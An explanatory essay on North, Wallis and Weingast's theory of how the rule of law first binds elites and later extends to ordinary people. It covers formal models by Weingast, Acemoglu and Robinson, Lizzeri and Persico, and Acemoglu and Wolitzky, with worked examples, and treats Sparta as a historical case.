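# Rule of Law Among Elites First, and Its Later Extension to Ordinary People

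## How North, Wallis and Weingast explain law that binds the elite first

The rule of law, in the ordinary sense, means that general and public rules bind everyone in a country, including those who govern it. For most of recorded history, courts instead protected a powerful few fairly well and everyone else poorly. Three American scholars built a theory around that fact: Douglass North, an economic historian who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, John Wallis, also an economic historian, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist. They outlined it in a working paper, *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006), and developed it in a book, *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). In their account, law that treats people alike begins as a way for powerful people to deal safely with one another. Some societies later extend it to the rest of the population, but this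 is not inevitable.

The rule of law among elites and its later extension to everyone else both need explaining. People strong enough to break a rule have little obvious reason to obey it. Once the elite (the people whose cooperation or violence a government must take into account) has courts that work for its own members, it has little obvious reason to open them to anyone else. North, Wallis and Weingast estimated in 2009 that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 per cent of the world's population, had completed both steps.

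### What counts as rule of law

Governing with laws is much older than the rule of law. A king who issues statutes and has judges punish his subjects under them uses law as an instrument, but nothing in this arrangement binds him. The emperor Justinian's code of Roman law contained the maxim that whatever pleases the prince is law. Under North and colleagues' definition, the rule of law requires that people with the appropriate legal standing can go to courts whose decisions are binding and unbiased, at least towards the elite. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a country may have it for land disputes and little else.

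North, Wallis and Weingast explain in a footnote that by "unbiased" they mean judges apply the laws fairly, not that the laws themselves are fair. A legal code may give earls more rights than knights, and knights more rights than peasants. Rule of law for elites requires only that judges treat all earls alike. Under the Salic law of the early medieval Franks, the penalty for killing a lord was far greater than for killing a slave, but a court that imposed the same penalty on everyone who killed a lord would be applying that law without bias.

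Wallis later found more precise terms for this. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2024), in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, distinguish identity rules from impersonal rules. The content or enforcement of an identity rule depends on who the person is, as when a charter gives one named company a monopoly or a legislature grants one named couple a divorce. An impersonal rule applies in the same way to everyone, or at least to everyone in a broad category. Nobles can be such a category, so a rule can treat all nobles alike and give peasants nothing. A society can therefore stop favouring particular members of its elite without extending the same treatment to anyone outside it.

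### How privileges keep the peace

North and colleagues start by imagining a region without government or law, where two warlords (their term is "violence specialists") live near each other. Each protects some clients, and each has more to fear from the other than from anyone else. If they agree to disarm, the first to do so risks being killed by the other. So both keep fighting, although both would be better off at peace.

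Two warlords can make peace if each recognises the other's control of the land, labour and trade in his own area. Those assets yield more in peacetime, and economists call the extra yield a rent, meaning income above the minimum needed to keep someone in an activity. In the book's example, a worker who would accept no less than $10 an hour for a job is paid $15, so her rent is $5 an hour. A warlord's rent from peace is the extra income his estates bring in when he is not fighting. He loses it as soon as he attacks, and his neighbour knows this and so can believe his promise to keep the peace. Both men stay armed, and the threat of violence is part of what makes the bargain hold.

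In the 2006 paper, North and colleagues concede that a warlord strong enough to win would do better to fight and take everything if he could be sure that no new rival would ever appear. But they think another armed rival always does appear. The rest of the argument depends on this empirical assumption about the supply of violence.

The two warlords then have a reason to make their areas richer, and they bring in other people to do it. One trader gets the sole right to trade across the border, which earns him a rent and gives him a stake in keeping both warlords in power. Priests, judges and large landholders get similar deals. On this theory, the most valuable privilege is permission to form an organisation whose contracts the rulers will enforce, because people who can organise have an easy advantage over people who cannot. North, Wallis and Weingast call the resulting bloc the dominant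 coalition, and the whole arrangement a natural state, or limited access order. They regard it as the normal form of human society over the last ten thousand years, not as a sickness that better policy could cure.

In 2008, after a disputed presidential election brought Kenya close to civil war, the rival camps of Mwai Kibaki and Raila Odinga agreed that Kibaki would remain president and Odinga would take a new post of prime minister. Lamoreaux and Wallis point out that this was a bargain between enemies. Rents have to go to the people most likely to start a fight, who are often not the ruler's friends.

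A coalition of this kind has to stay fairly small. Each new member adds less to the government's security than the last and takes a share of the rents. Past some point the shares are too small to keep anyone loyal. Existing members also lose bargaining power as the coalition grows, since the government can more easily do without any one of them. Ordinary people are left out because the government's survival does not depend on their support. They cannot punish it for breaking a promise, so they cannot rely on the rights a constitution grants them. They invest less, work slowly when their lord is not looking, and attach themselves to a patron if they can find one.

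The alternative is an open access order, in which anyone who meets general conditions may form a company, a party or a church and have the courts enforce its agreements. Here the government does hold a monopoly of violence. It is restrained by the large number of organisations that can turn political when officials break the rules, including many not founded for political purposes.

### Three conditions on the doorstep

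Business in a natural state depends on personal relationships. A merchant trusts another because they will deal again next year or share a patron, which limits how many people he can deal with. North and colleagues name three "doorstep conditions" that elites need before they can deal safely with other elites they don't know.

The first is rule of law for elites. It grows out of mediation. Quarrels over privileges endanger the peace, so every coalition has members whose job is to settle them. Powerful people mostly benefit from predictable rulings, but they are unequal in power, and nobody will keep enforcing a law that treats them as equals. One compromise is to have separate rules for separate ranks. Sometimes the ranks then merge, as they did over several centuries among English landholders. In the 2009 book, North and colleagues explain why a shared right lasts better than a private favour.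 If a king cancels one man's special privilege, others can ignore it, but if he seizes one landholder's inheritance, every landholder sees a precedent that could be used against him.

The second condition is organisations that outlive their members. A partnership has to be formed again when a partner dies, but a corporation carries on, and its promises bind people who have not yet joined it. This depends on the first condition, because courts have to treat the organisation as a legal person. It also requires a state that outlives its rulers. Kings in medieval Europe often felt no duty to repay their predecessors' debts, and Roman emperors routinely ignored the wills of dead emperors, sometimes killing the named heir. If a ruler's promises lapse when he dies, he cannot guarantee other people's promises. North, Wallis and Weingast's main example of a state that solved this problem is England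 after the settlement of 1688–89, which made the king and Parliament jointly liable for the public debt. Once both the state and its corporations last in this way, people can deal with an organisation such as the Bank of England without knowing any of its bankers.

The third condition is consolidated control of the military, which means that one organisation commands all the armed forces and accepted conventions govern when it may use them against members of the coalition. A professional army is not enough to meet this condition, and neither is a civilian cabinet if it needs the army's backing to stay in office or if the generals choose their own successors. The authors consider this the hardest condition to reach. Peace in a natural state depends on many factions holding weapons, so anyone who disarms gives up the threat that makes the others respect his privileges. If one faction does seize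 all the force, the result is usually a tyranny, which is generally short because the other factions have no reason to trust it and so have good reason to rearm.

So the unarmed part of the elite must be able to discipline an army without having one. The book's solution is for commanders to decide how to fight, while a separate body decides when to fight and how much to spend. That body can resist the commanders only if it represents rich, durable organisations with secure legal rights, so the solution depends on the first two conditions. Even so, North and colleagues call consolidated control the hardest concept in their book to understand, and they admit that its causes are too entangled to separate neatly.

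They also became more cautious about the order of the conditions. The 2006 paper presents them as a sequence in which each builds on the last. The book says that the first countries to make the change followed this order, but that it may not be necessary. The Soviet Union had full control over its army and was still a natural state. Mexico has chartered banks that are durable on paper, yet their owners, who are members of the elite, cannot get courts to enforce property rights in land well enough to support mortgages. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee an open access society. Classical Athens, Republican Rome and the Renaissance cities of northern Italy all seem to have met them, and none became one. North, Wallis and Weingast illustrated these points with historical examples but did not test them. Other researchers have since looked for the conditions in cross-country statistics.

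### Why the circle might widen

The second step is harder to explain, because it has to begin with people who benefit from excluding others. North and colleagues therefore require that each change along the way suit members of the dominant coalition when they make it, even if the eventual result is not what they wanted. In their theory the elite is a set of rivals who could hardly decide anything together, so they do not explain the step as a joint decision to share power.

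An elite may open its courts to more people because its own members gain from it. They can safely contract with more people, and shares in a company are worth more if any buyer can rely on the law to protect shareholders. The courts already exist, so admitting extra users costs little. But new entrants may compete away the rents that keep the peace. Wider access can last only if most of the elite gains overall, and the 2006 paper names four "transition mechanisms" that might bring this about.

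North, Wallis and Weingast think the fiscal mechanism may be the most important, and their example is banking in Massachusetts. In the early nineteenth century every American state tightly restricted who could open a bank. In the 1810s Massachusetts began to tax bank capital to keep newcomers out. Officials then noticed that the tax brought in more than the dividends on the state's own bank shares. The state sold its shares and let new banks open freely. By the early 1830s the tax supplied more than half of the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks and more bank capital than any other state. Several other New England states copied Massachusetts, and open entry into banking began to spread widely in the 1840s.

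North, Wallis and Weingast discuss the other three mechanisms more briefly. In the regulatory mechanism, a rule that creates a privilege in one market opens another. Fourteenth-century England set up a monopoly over the export of raw wool but let anyone produce it. This did not trouble the great landowners, who raised most of the sheep. The third mechanism is representation. Once a parliament exists for some people, it is easier to add a few more. The last is military and economic competition between countries. A state that needs mass armies may offer its soldiers political rights, as some historians believe Greek cities did for the hoplites, the heavily armed infantry who fought in close ranks.

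The Massachusetts case is concrete and fits the theory well, since nobody involved set out to open access to outsiders. But it explains less about law for ordinary people, because the newcomers had enough capital to found a bank and the state let them in for payment. The military mechanism is also a trade, of rights for service. Neither mechanism would operate where outsiders have nothing the elite wants.

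The 2009 book shifts the emphasis from gain to fear. North and colleagues argue that the worst threat to a powerful person's privileges is another faction of the powerful, and that members of the elite can protect themselves by turning particular privileges into rights that all of them hold. Around 1800, politicians in Britain, France and the United States saw parties and corporations as dangerous tools of faction. By 1880 all three countries had competing parties and let people form corporations in many fields by meeting standard requirements. North and colleagues also argue that once the law defines rights impersonally, wider groups quickly gain them, because competition among many organisations protects everyone's rights better. This argument about stability may well be right, but it gives little reason why a landlord in 1800 would have wanted his labourers included.

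### The later version: impersonal rules

Wallis has since put impersonal rules, which treat everyone the same, at the centre of the theory. In *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development* (2022), he writes that a handful of societies began to make and enforce such rules on a broad scale in the middle of the nineteenth century. He gives special importance to default rules, which he describes as rules that people enforce but do not follow. In contract law, for example, two firms may run their business by private understandings that are very different from the statute, but still depend on the statute because each knows what a court will do if they fall out.

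With Naomi Lamoreaux, an economic historian at Yale, Wallis then applied the idea to democracy. Rich countries are mostly democracies, but Lamoreaux and Wallis found no clear link between income and democracy among poor ones. They compared income per head in 2000 with a standard score of how democratic each country's institutions are, leaving out the Middle Eastern oil producers. The correlation was 0.55 across all the remaining countries, but only 0.08 among the 66 poorest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that elections alone do not make a country rich. Under identity rules, a party wins by promising particular favours to each faction in its alliance, and any faction that feels unfairly treated can offer its support to the other side for a better deal. Adding elections makes these bargains harder to strike and raises the demand for favours.

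When laws have to be general, parties have much less to offer factions in return for support. Parties become fewer, last longer and compete on programmes. Their leaders expect to lose some elections and return to office later, so they would rather not set a precedent for rigging the rules that their opponents could follow. Firms and interest groups also have reason to resist favours to their rivals. Lamoreaux and Wallis think these forces have held since the late nineteenth century in the countries that first adopted impersonal rules, but leave open whether they will always be strong enough.

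This version does not fit well with the idea that law reaches the elite first and the people afterwards. In most American states by 1850, nearly all white men could vote, but 80 to 90 per cent of the bills that legislatures passed still granted favours to named people, companies or places. Britain adopted general rules for companies when most men still could not vote. Political rights seem to come first in some countries and impersonal law in others.

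### Does the theory explain, or only classify?

One objection to the theory is that it sorts societies into types better than it explains who moves them from one type to another, and why. The political scientist Robert Bates (2010) notes in his review of the book that North, Wallis and Weingast do set out conditions under which a society can make the move. Those conditions, however, do not identify who acts on them. The authors partly concede this in their preface, which describes the book as a conceptual framework with no formal model or firm predictions. To know whether a particular elite will extend its law, a reader would need to know who would propose the change and what they would get from it.

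Part of the answer has come from other scholars. Van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2015), in *The economics of the limited access order*, built what they believe is the first formal model of a natural state. Each violence specialist in it chooses between joining the elite and becoming a bandit. If there are e members of the elite and b bandits, the elite controls this share of production:

θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + bᵐ)

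Here m, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much numbers matter, and θ, which is at least 1, measures how much better organised the elite is. With equal numbers and θ at 4, the elite controls four fifths of production. Its members only tax their part, because a heavy tax discourages work, while bandits take everything they can reach. People move between the elite and banditry until both bring the same income. The model produces a large elite only where its members gain a lot from cooperating against bandits. Oddly, it also predicts that in more productive societies the elite does best to tax lightly, so its members earn less and more specialists turn to banditry.

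The model supplies actors and motives for the first stage, in which law binds elites, and shows that order among the powerful is not automatic. It cannot help explain the later extension to ordinary people because, for simplicity, it treats all violence specialists as identical and leaves out organisations. Van Besouw and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out studying the move to open access.

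Lamoreaux and Wallis best answer the objection for that move, because their history names the people involved. After Indiana defaulted on its debts, delegates there wrote a duty to pass general laws into the state constitution. Republican leaders in Pennsylvania did the same because they had concluded that special favours were splitting their party. British members of Parliament were overworked. Railway bills rose from about 150 a session in the late 1830s to more than 600 in 1846, and Parliament standardised their terms to get through them. Germany made partial reforms and stalled. Lamoreaux and Wallis find no common route and admit that little is known about how such changes happen.

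Hazel Gray, who studies the politics of development, makes a more basic criticism in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development* (2016). She argues that the theory still assumes that individuals maximise their returns in much the same way in every century, and that it compares real societies with an ideal market without rents. She also thinks it neglects how the control of violence affects people's rights and freedom, a criticism that bears directly on the second step. The delegates, party leaders and members of Parliament who brought in general laws already had seats and votes, and their motives explain why they stopped handing out favours among themselves and their supporters. Farm labourers without seats or votes could gain from the new laws, but they had no part in the bargaining.

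## Why the powerful would share their legal protections: four models

If labourers had no part in the bargaining over general laws, then either someone who did take part had a reason to include them or they forced their way in. Economists and political scientists have written formal models of both routes. Such a model specifies the players, their choices and what each player gets. Its equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Four of these models give clearly different answers. Two concern legal treatment, and the other two explain why elites extended the right to vote. The voting models bear on law only if new voters use their votes to get equal treatment.

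### A ruler who can play one group against another

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and would like to take their property. He can take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. He fails only if both groups challenge him, and a group that challenges him suffers a loss whether or not the challenge succeeds.

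Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign numerical payoffs to the game for a laboratory experiment. An abuse takes 6 from its victim but gives the ruler only 3, because half of what he seizes is destroyed. If he shares, he gives 1 of those 3 to the other group. Suppose the ruler starts with 6 and each group with 8, a group loses 1 by challenging him, and a ruler who meets resistance from both groups ends up with nothing. The payoffs are then as follows, in the order ruler, A, B.

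| Ruler's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Abuse A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuse B, share with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuse both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler abuses A and shares with B. B gets 9 by staying quiet, and only 8 or 7 by challenging, depending on what A does, so B stays quiet. A can foresee this and also stays quiet, since 2 is better than 1. The ruler gets 8, instead of the 6 he would get by leaving everyone alone. The same reasoning applies if he abuses B and shares with A. Abusing both groups is also an equilibrium, but only if each expects the other to do nothing. If the game is played once and nobody randomises, these are the only three equilibria. The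 ruler doesn't respect everyone's property in any of them, although doing so would give the three players the largest total, 22.

If B is the elite and A is everyone else, the game describes a country where only some people's property is safe, and where nobody who could change this wants to.

Things can go better if the same players meet again and again. Suppose each group challenges every abuse as long as the other has always done so, and gives up for good once the other has stayed quiet. B now gains 2 by accepting a share today (9 instead of 7) but loses 6 in every later period (2 instead of 8). Let δ, the discount factor, be what one unit received next period is worth today. B resists if

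2 ≤ 6δ / (1 − δ)

which means δ must be at least 1/4. That is a low bar, since most people value next year's income at far more than a quarter of this year's. But steady abuse of A is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient everyone is. Patience makes equal protection possible without making it likely. The groups also have to expect each other to resist, and for that they need to agree on what counts as an abuse. Weingast thinks a constitution or a pact can settle this. In Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, he adds that constitutions often come out of crises, with England's revolution of 1688 as a main example.

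In Cason and Mui's experiment, 378 people played repeated versions of the game for money. Repetition reduced abuse, but the leaders still tried to divide the other two players at least half the time. Repetition also helps the leader, who can punish a favoured player for siding with the victim. In eight-round games where abuse persisted and only the favoured player resisted in the first round, the leader made that player the next victim in 8 of 9 cases. When the experimenters hid the players' identities from the leader, favoured players resisted more often. Letting the two players send each other private messages also cut abuse substantially. Weingast's players are groups rather than individuals, but Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of abuse and resistance when a group made each decision.

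In Weingast's account, a privileged group defends outsiders when it fears being the next victim and trusts them to support it. This requires that the group need the outsiders' help. If it could restrain the ruler alone, as the leader's supporters can in Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), nothing in the game would lead it to defend anyone else. Weingast and Sonia Mittal describe a partial order of this kind in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*. They argue that American democracy was again self-enforcing after the Civil War, but only for white men.

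### Promises that the poor do not believe

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model the extension of the vote as a response to the threat of revolution. A rich minority holds all the votes, but the poor majority can sometimes organise a revolution, for example during a war or a depression. Revolution ruins the rich and destroys part of the country's wealth, so both sides could gain from a bargain. The rich can offer to tax themselves and pay the poor, but the poor know that nothing will stop the rich from withdrawing the payments once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes even when revolution is no longer a threat.

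A simplified version of the model shows when the rich have to extend the vote. Let the payment to the poor be 1 per period, let the discount factor δ be 0.9, and let q be the chance that the threat of revolution returns in any later period. Without the vote, the poor get 1 now and later payments only when they are a threat, which is worth 1 + 9q. With the vote, they get 1 in every period, which is worth 10. Suppose they value a revolution at 5. If q is 0.1, the promise of payments without the vote is worth only 1.9, so the rich must extend the franchise to prevent a revolt. If q is 0.8, the promise is worth 8.2, so the rich can prevent a revolt by paying the poor and keep the vote to themselves.

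The model's most distinctive prediction is therefore that a rare threat leads to more lasting rights than a constant one. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret imperial Germany as an example, because its strong workers' movement obtained social insurance well before effective democracy. Economists have also tested the general idea that fear drives reform, using the riots that came before Britain's Reform Act of 1832.

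The inference from voting rights to legal equality is weak. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) observe in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* that studies of democratisation do not focus on whether equality before the law came with it. In the American states of 1850, for example, a wide franchise had not ended government by favour.

### When favours become too expensive

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), explain the extension of the vote without relying on the threat of revolution. In their model, politicians compete for votes by promising either favours to particular voters or a public good that benefits everyone. When the electorate is small, favours are attractive because a politician needs to please only a few people to win.

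A hypothetical town with 50 voters has a budget of 120, which could build a sewer worth 3 to each resident. A politician can win a majority against the sewer by dividing the 120 among 26 voters, who get about 4.6 each, while the other 24 get nothing. Voters then receive 2.4 on average, less than the sewer would have given them. If 50 more residents get the vote, a majority is 51 people, and 120 divided among them comes to less than 2.4 each, so no set of favours can win a majority against the sewer.

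The original voters gain from this if they do not know who would have been among the 26 receiving favours, while those who are sure of their favours lose. So the elite is divided, and reform should come when public goods grow more valuable compared with favours. Lizzeri and Persico apply this to nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded cities badly needed clean water and sanitation.

This model is the closest to Lamoreaux and Wallis's account of general laws. A general law is like a sewer in that a politician cannot give it to his supporters and withhold it from everyone else. But the model's result depends on how much the new voters value the sewer. If the 50 newcomers valued it at only 1 each, a politician could buy all their votes for little more than 50 and win with the support of one old voter. The model also requires that the elite already have competitive elections, so it explains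 little about countries where a monarch changed the law by decree.

### Giving up immunity to get more effort from everyone

Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask whether an elite that holds all the political power and faces no revolt would ever choose to be subject to the same punishments as everyone else.

A share α of the people are elite and the rest are ordinary. In each period everyone decides how much effort to make. Effort can mean work, military service or simply not taking other people's property. Each unit costs the person who makes it one unit, and the benefits go to everyone. An effort of e produces a benefit f(e), with diminishing returns. If ordinary people make effort x and elite members make effort y, everyone receives

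B = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(y)

Everyone can see who shirks. A shirker enjoys B once more, and then other people stop cooperating with him. The state can also punish him. An ordinary shirker suffers g per period and an elite shirker suffers ρg, where ρ is 0 if the elite is above the law and 1 if the law treats it like everyone else. Averaged over time, a person who keeps working gets B minus his effort. An ordinary shirker gets (1 − δ)B − g, because he receives B in the first period only. Comparing the two gives the conditions under which people work:

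x ≤ δB + g (ordinary people)

y ≤ δB + ρg (elite members)

In both conditions δB is the value of future cooperation, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the carrot. The punishment is the stick.

The elite chooses ρ and the expected levels of effort so as to make its own payoff, B − y, as large as possible. It always demands as much from ordinary people as their condition allows. What it demands of itself depends on two gains from working harder. Let f′ be the extra benefit from one more unit of effort. More elite effort brings a direct benefit of αf′(y). It also makes cooperation more valuable, so ordinary people will work harder rather than lose it, and their extra work raises the value of cooperation again. After adding up all these rounds, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the elite gains from working harder as long as

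αf′(y) + δ(1 − α)f′(x) > 1

The elite as a group may want more effort from its members than they would make without the threat of punishment. If so, it gains by making them punishable.

A small example built from these conditions shows the choice. Suppose a quarter of the people are elite and δ is 0.4. A person's first unit of effort yields a benefit of 3, the next seven yield 2 each, and any further units yield 1 each. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use smooth curves, but steps keep most of the numbers whole. The table compares an exempt elite with one that faces the same punishment as everyone else and works as hard as its condition allows.

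| Punishment g | Elite's position | Ordinary effort | Elite effort | Ordinary payoff | Elite payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No punishment for anyone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Exempt | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | Same as everyone | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Exempt | 10 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | Same as everyone | 12.7 | 12.7 | 9 | 9 |

When g is 1 and the elite is exempt from punishment, B is 12.5. Future cooperation is worth 0.4 × 12.5 = 5, so elite members make effort 5. Ordinary people, who also fear punishment, make effort 6. The elite would be better off if everybody made effort 7, which would raise B to 15. But future cooperation would then be worth only 0.4 × 15 = 6, so each elite member would shirk. If elite members also face punishment, the threat adds 1 to that 6, which is enough for them to make effort 7. Each elite member gains 0.5 by giving up immunity, and each ordinary person gains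 1.5.

When g is 4, fear alone makes ordinary people work hard. Extra effort from them would yield little, so the elite has little reason to encourage it by working harder itself. It makes one unit of effort and keeps 14, compared with 9 under equal law. In this example the elite chooses full equality up to g = 1.2, complete exemption from g = 1.5, and partial equality in the narrow range between. At g = 1.25 it accepts four fifths of the punishment that ordinary people face.

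Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove the general version of this result, that harsher available punishment makes equality before the law less likely. They consider it their most important finding. It runs against an older argument by North and Weingast, in which rulers limit their own power so that people will be willing to invest. In the simplest reading of that argument, a ruler who can seize more has more need to accept such limits.

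A higher marginal return to effort, meaning a larger benefit from each additional unit, has the opposite effect. If units after the eighth yielded 2 instead of 1 in the harsh case, as they might in a war for survival, the elite would get 23 under equal law and 21 if exempt, so it would choose equality. Greater wealth alone does not lead the elite to choose equality. If g is 1 again and the first unit of effort yields 4 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, everyone is richer, with 9.5 for each ordinary person and 10.5 for each elite member, but the elite now prefers to stay above the law. Cooperation is valuable enough that the elite gets all the effort it wants from its own members without punishing them. The model therefore does not support the common idea that legal equality follows from prosperity.

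A larger elite also favours equality, if effort is equally productive in both groups, because the elite itself receives more of the benefit of its effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this to the claim that rule of law for elites, one of the doorstep conditions, prepares the way for wider law. In an extension of the model with dukes whom nobody can punish and barons whom the dukes can punish, more power for the barons usually leads to more equality. The effect of private wealth among the elite is less clear. In an earlier version, *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2018), a richer elite works less, which counts against equality. The 2020 version adds an effect that favours equality: rich people have less to fear from losing other people's cooperation, so more punishment may be needed to keep them working.

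The result about punishment is the most robust of these. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analysed a version in which people meet in pairs and most of the benefit of a person's effort can go to the partner. Harsher punishment still reduced equality, but the other results needed extra conditions.

Their example of reform without pressure from below is Japan. Until the 1860s only the samurai, a hereditary warrior class, had the right to bear arms. American warships forced the country to open to trade in 1853–54, and the reformers who took power in 1868 set out to strengthen it against foreign threats. They disarmed the samurai, recruited soldiers from all classes and ended the ban on marriage between samurai and commoners. A constitution later introduced due process and private property for all Japanese. Foreign danger had raised the value of everyone's effort, as the model requires. But a group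 of regional officials and court nobles imposed the reforms on the rest of the elite, and most samurai lost by them, whereas the basic model assumes a united elite that gives up its own privileges because it expects to gain.

The model also does not explain who would punish the elite. It assumes a state that punishes whoever the equilibrium requires, without the interests that real police and judges have. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave the problem of making police and judges independent for later work.

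A more serious gap is probably that the model takes g as given. The elite always gains from harsher punishment of ordinary people, and in the example its payoff rises from 8 to 14. An elite that could choose g would raise it and would have no reason to accept equal law. So the explanation depends on whatever stops the elite from punishing more harshly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest cheap weapons, political organisation among ordinary people and changing moral standards. The first two explain equal law by outsiders' ability to resist, as the models of Weingast and of Acemoglu and Robinson do.

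### Evidence that would separate the models

In each model, the outsiders have leverage through something they can withhold or threaten to do. This leverage differs from model to model, so what historians should find just before and after an extension of rights depends on which model is correct.

| Model | Outsiders' leverage | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would count against it |
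|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination against a ruler (Weingast) | Their help in resisting him | Privileged groups defend outsiders' rights after the ruler has turned on some of the privileged, and a pact states common limits | Privileged groups extend rights while they are secure and need no allies |
| Fear of revolt (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Revolution | Votes follow soon after unrest that people expect to fade, while constant unrest brings payments instead | Reform comes in quiet years, with no recent threat |
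| Public goods over favours (Lizzeri and Persico) | Votes, in numbers too large to buy with favours | The elite splits, members without patronage support reform, and spending then moves towards public goods | The elite concedes as a bloc, or favours continue as before |
| Effort from everyone (Acemoglu and Wolitzky) | Work and service that fear alone cannot fully extract | Limits on punishment, or a sudden need for more effort, come before equal law, and both elite and ordinary people then work harder | Elites accept equal law although they can punish freely, or when ordinary people's effort matters little to them |

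## Sparta and Athens: law among citizens, with slaves and subjects outside it

Between about 600 and 300 BC the Greeks lived in roughly a thousand self-governing cities. In Sparta, full-time soldiers lived off the farm work of a subject people called the helots. In Athens, a democracy from 508 BC, poor citizens voted and judged lawsuits beside rich ones, while slaves from abroad did much of the work. Neither city could defend itself without its citizens, so in both the elite was all citizen men, including many who were not rich. The law among these men could be enforced even against a king or a general. Non-citizens got some legal protection in Athens and almost none in Sparta.

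### Equal citizens and a yearly declaration of war

Ober and Weingast (2016) estimate in *The Sparta Game* that about 250,000 people lived in Sparta's territory in the sixth century BC, when it had the most citizens. About 35,000 belonged to citizen families and 160,000 were helots. The remaining 55,000 were perioikoi, free people in dependent towns who served in the army but had no vote. Ober and Weingast call these numbers very rough, and there is no ancient census to check them against.

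Spartan citizens called themselves the "Similars". They all went through the same military training as boys, and each had land that helots farmed for him, so he never had to work. Every citizen dined with his regiment and contributed the same amount of food. Custom stopped rich men from showing off in their houses and clothes, although they could own much more land than their neighbours. A man who could not supply his share of the food, or who failed in battle, lost his citizenship.

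Sparta's two kings also had to obey the law. Each year the citizens elected five officials called ephors, who could imprison a king, according to the historian Thucydides. Xenophon, writing a little later, says that every month each king swore to rule by the laws and the ephors swore to keep his throne secure if he did. In 403 BC the city's elders, the ephors and the other king tried King Pausanias and acquitted him. Eight years later, after a failed campaign, a court sentenced him to death and he fled. This is impressive for rule of law among an elite, but the courts were basic. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, points out that the city had no written laws, specialist jurists or popular juries.

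Helots had no legal redress against a citizen who killed them. Each new board of ephors declared war on them, which also spared the killer the religious pollution that Greeks attached to murder. Bands of young Spartans killed helots who stood out in any way. Cartledge thinks Sparta may be the only state in history to have formally declared war on its own main workforce. The evidence for the declaration is thin. It comes from Plutarch, who wrote around AD 100 and cited a lost work by Aristotle. Aristotle himself wrote after Sparta had lost most of its helots. Cartledge accepts the report, and a better-attested document also shows that Sparta feared its helots. In a treaty of 421 BC, Athens promised to help Sparta if "the slave population" revolted.

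### Why the citizens needed both equality and terror

*The Sparta Game* starts from a principle Weingast had worked out with North and the political scientist Gary Cox. A natural state stays peaceful only if each powerful man's share of the rents matches the damage he could do by fighting. In most of these states some men are far more dangerous than others, so their shares differ. But Spartans fought on foot in close ranks, where a poor man was worth as much as a rich man with the same training, so their shares had to be equal.

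The old landed families did not want to give up their estates. Ober and Weingast suggest that the common meals solved this problem by making consumption equal, at least in public, while wealth stayed unequal. Since everyone ate what the poorest member could supply, the rich also had a reason to see that the poorest had decent farms.

Those farms came from conquest. Ober and Weingast suppose that Sparta was an ordinary city under a small rich elite until military setbacks in the seventh or early sixth century BC threatened its hold on Messenia, the region to its west. The elite then recruited other free Spartans by promising them Messenian land, with Messenians to work it. On this account, the bargain that widened Sparta's elite also enslaved its neighbours. The account is a reconstruction, and Ober and Weingast say that the ancient sources contain little about the crisis. They also say they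 do not know why the Spartans chose shared meals over an alternative such as a tax on the rich.

Once the system existed, terror kept the helots producing the food that equality among citizens depended on, and that equality kept the poorer citizens willing to take part in the terror. Helots outnumbered citizen families by more than four to one, and a successful revolt would have ruined every citizen, so each man had a reason to watch the others for slack training, private luxury or leniency towards helots. A citizen who sought legal protection for his helots would have undermined the arrangement that protected him.

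### How the citizens disappeared

The rules that kept Spartan citizens equal also reduced their number. Inheritance gradually concentrated land in fewer families, and conquest no longer added any. When a man could no longer bring his food to the mess, the law required his fellow members to expel him. A richer family took over his land, the remaining members ate a little better, and the army lost one man in several thousand. Ober and Weingast stress that this required no malice, because everyone was obeying the law and most of them gained by it.

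Ancient figures for the number of Spartan citizens vary in reliability. Herodotus gives about 8,000 in 480 BC, in a speech he attributes to an exiled Spartan king. Ober and Weingast start from 9,000 in the mid-sixth century. That figure deserves less trust because it matches the number of farms that Plutarch says the legendary lawgiver Lycurgus handed out. They also say 1,300 Spartans fought at the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC, where Thebes destroyed Sparta's power. Xenophon, a contemporary, counted about 700 there, and 1,300 makes more sense as an estimate of all the remaining citizens. Aristotle says the number later fell below 1,000. Although the totals are uncertain, the number of citizens clearly collapsed, and it did so while the population of Greece as a whole was growing.

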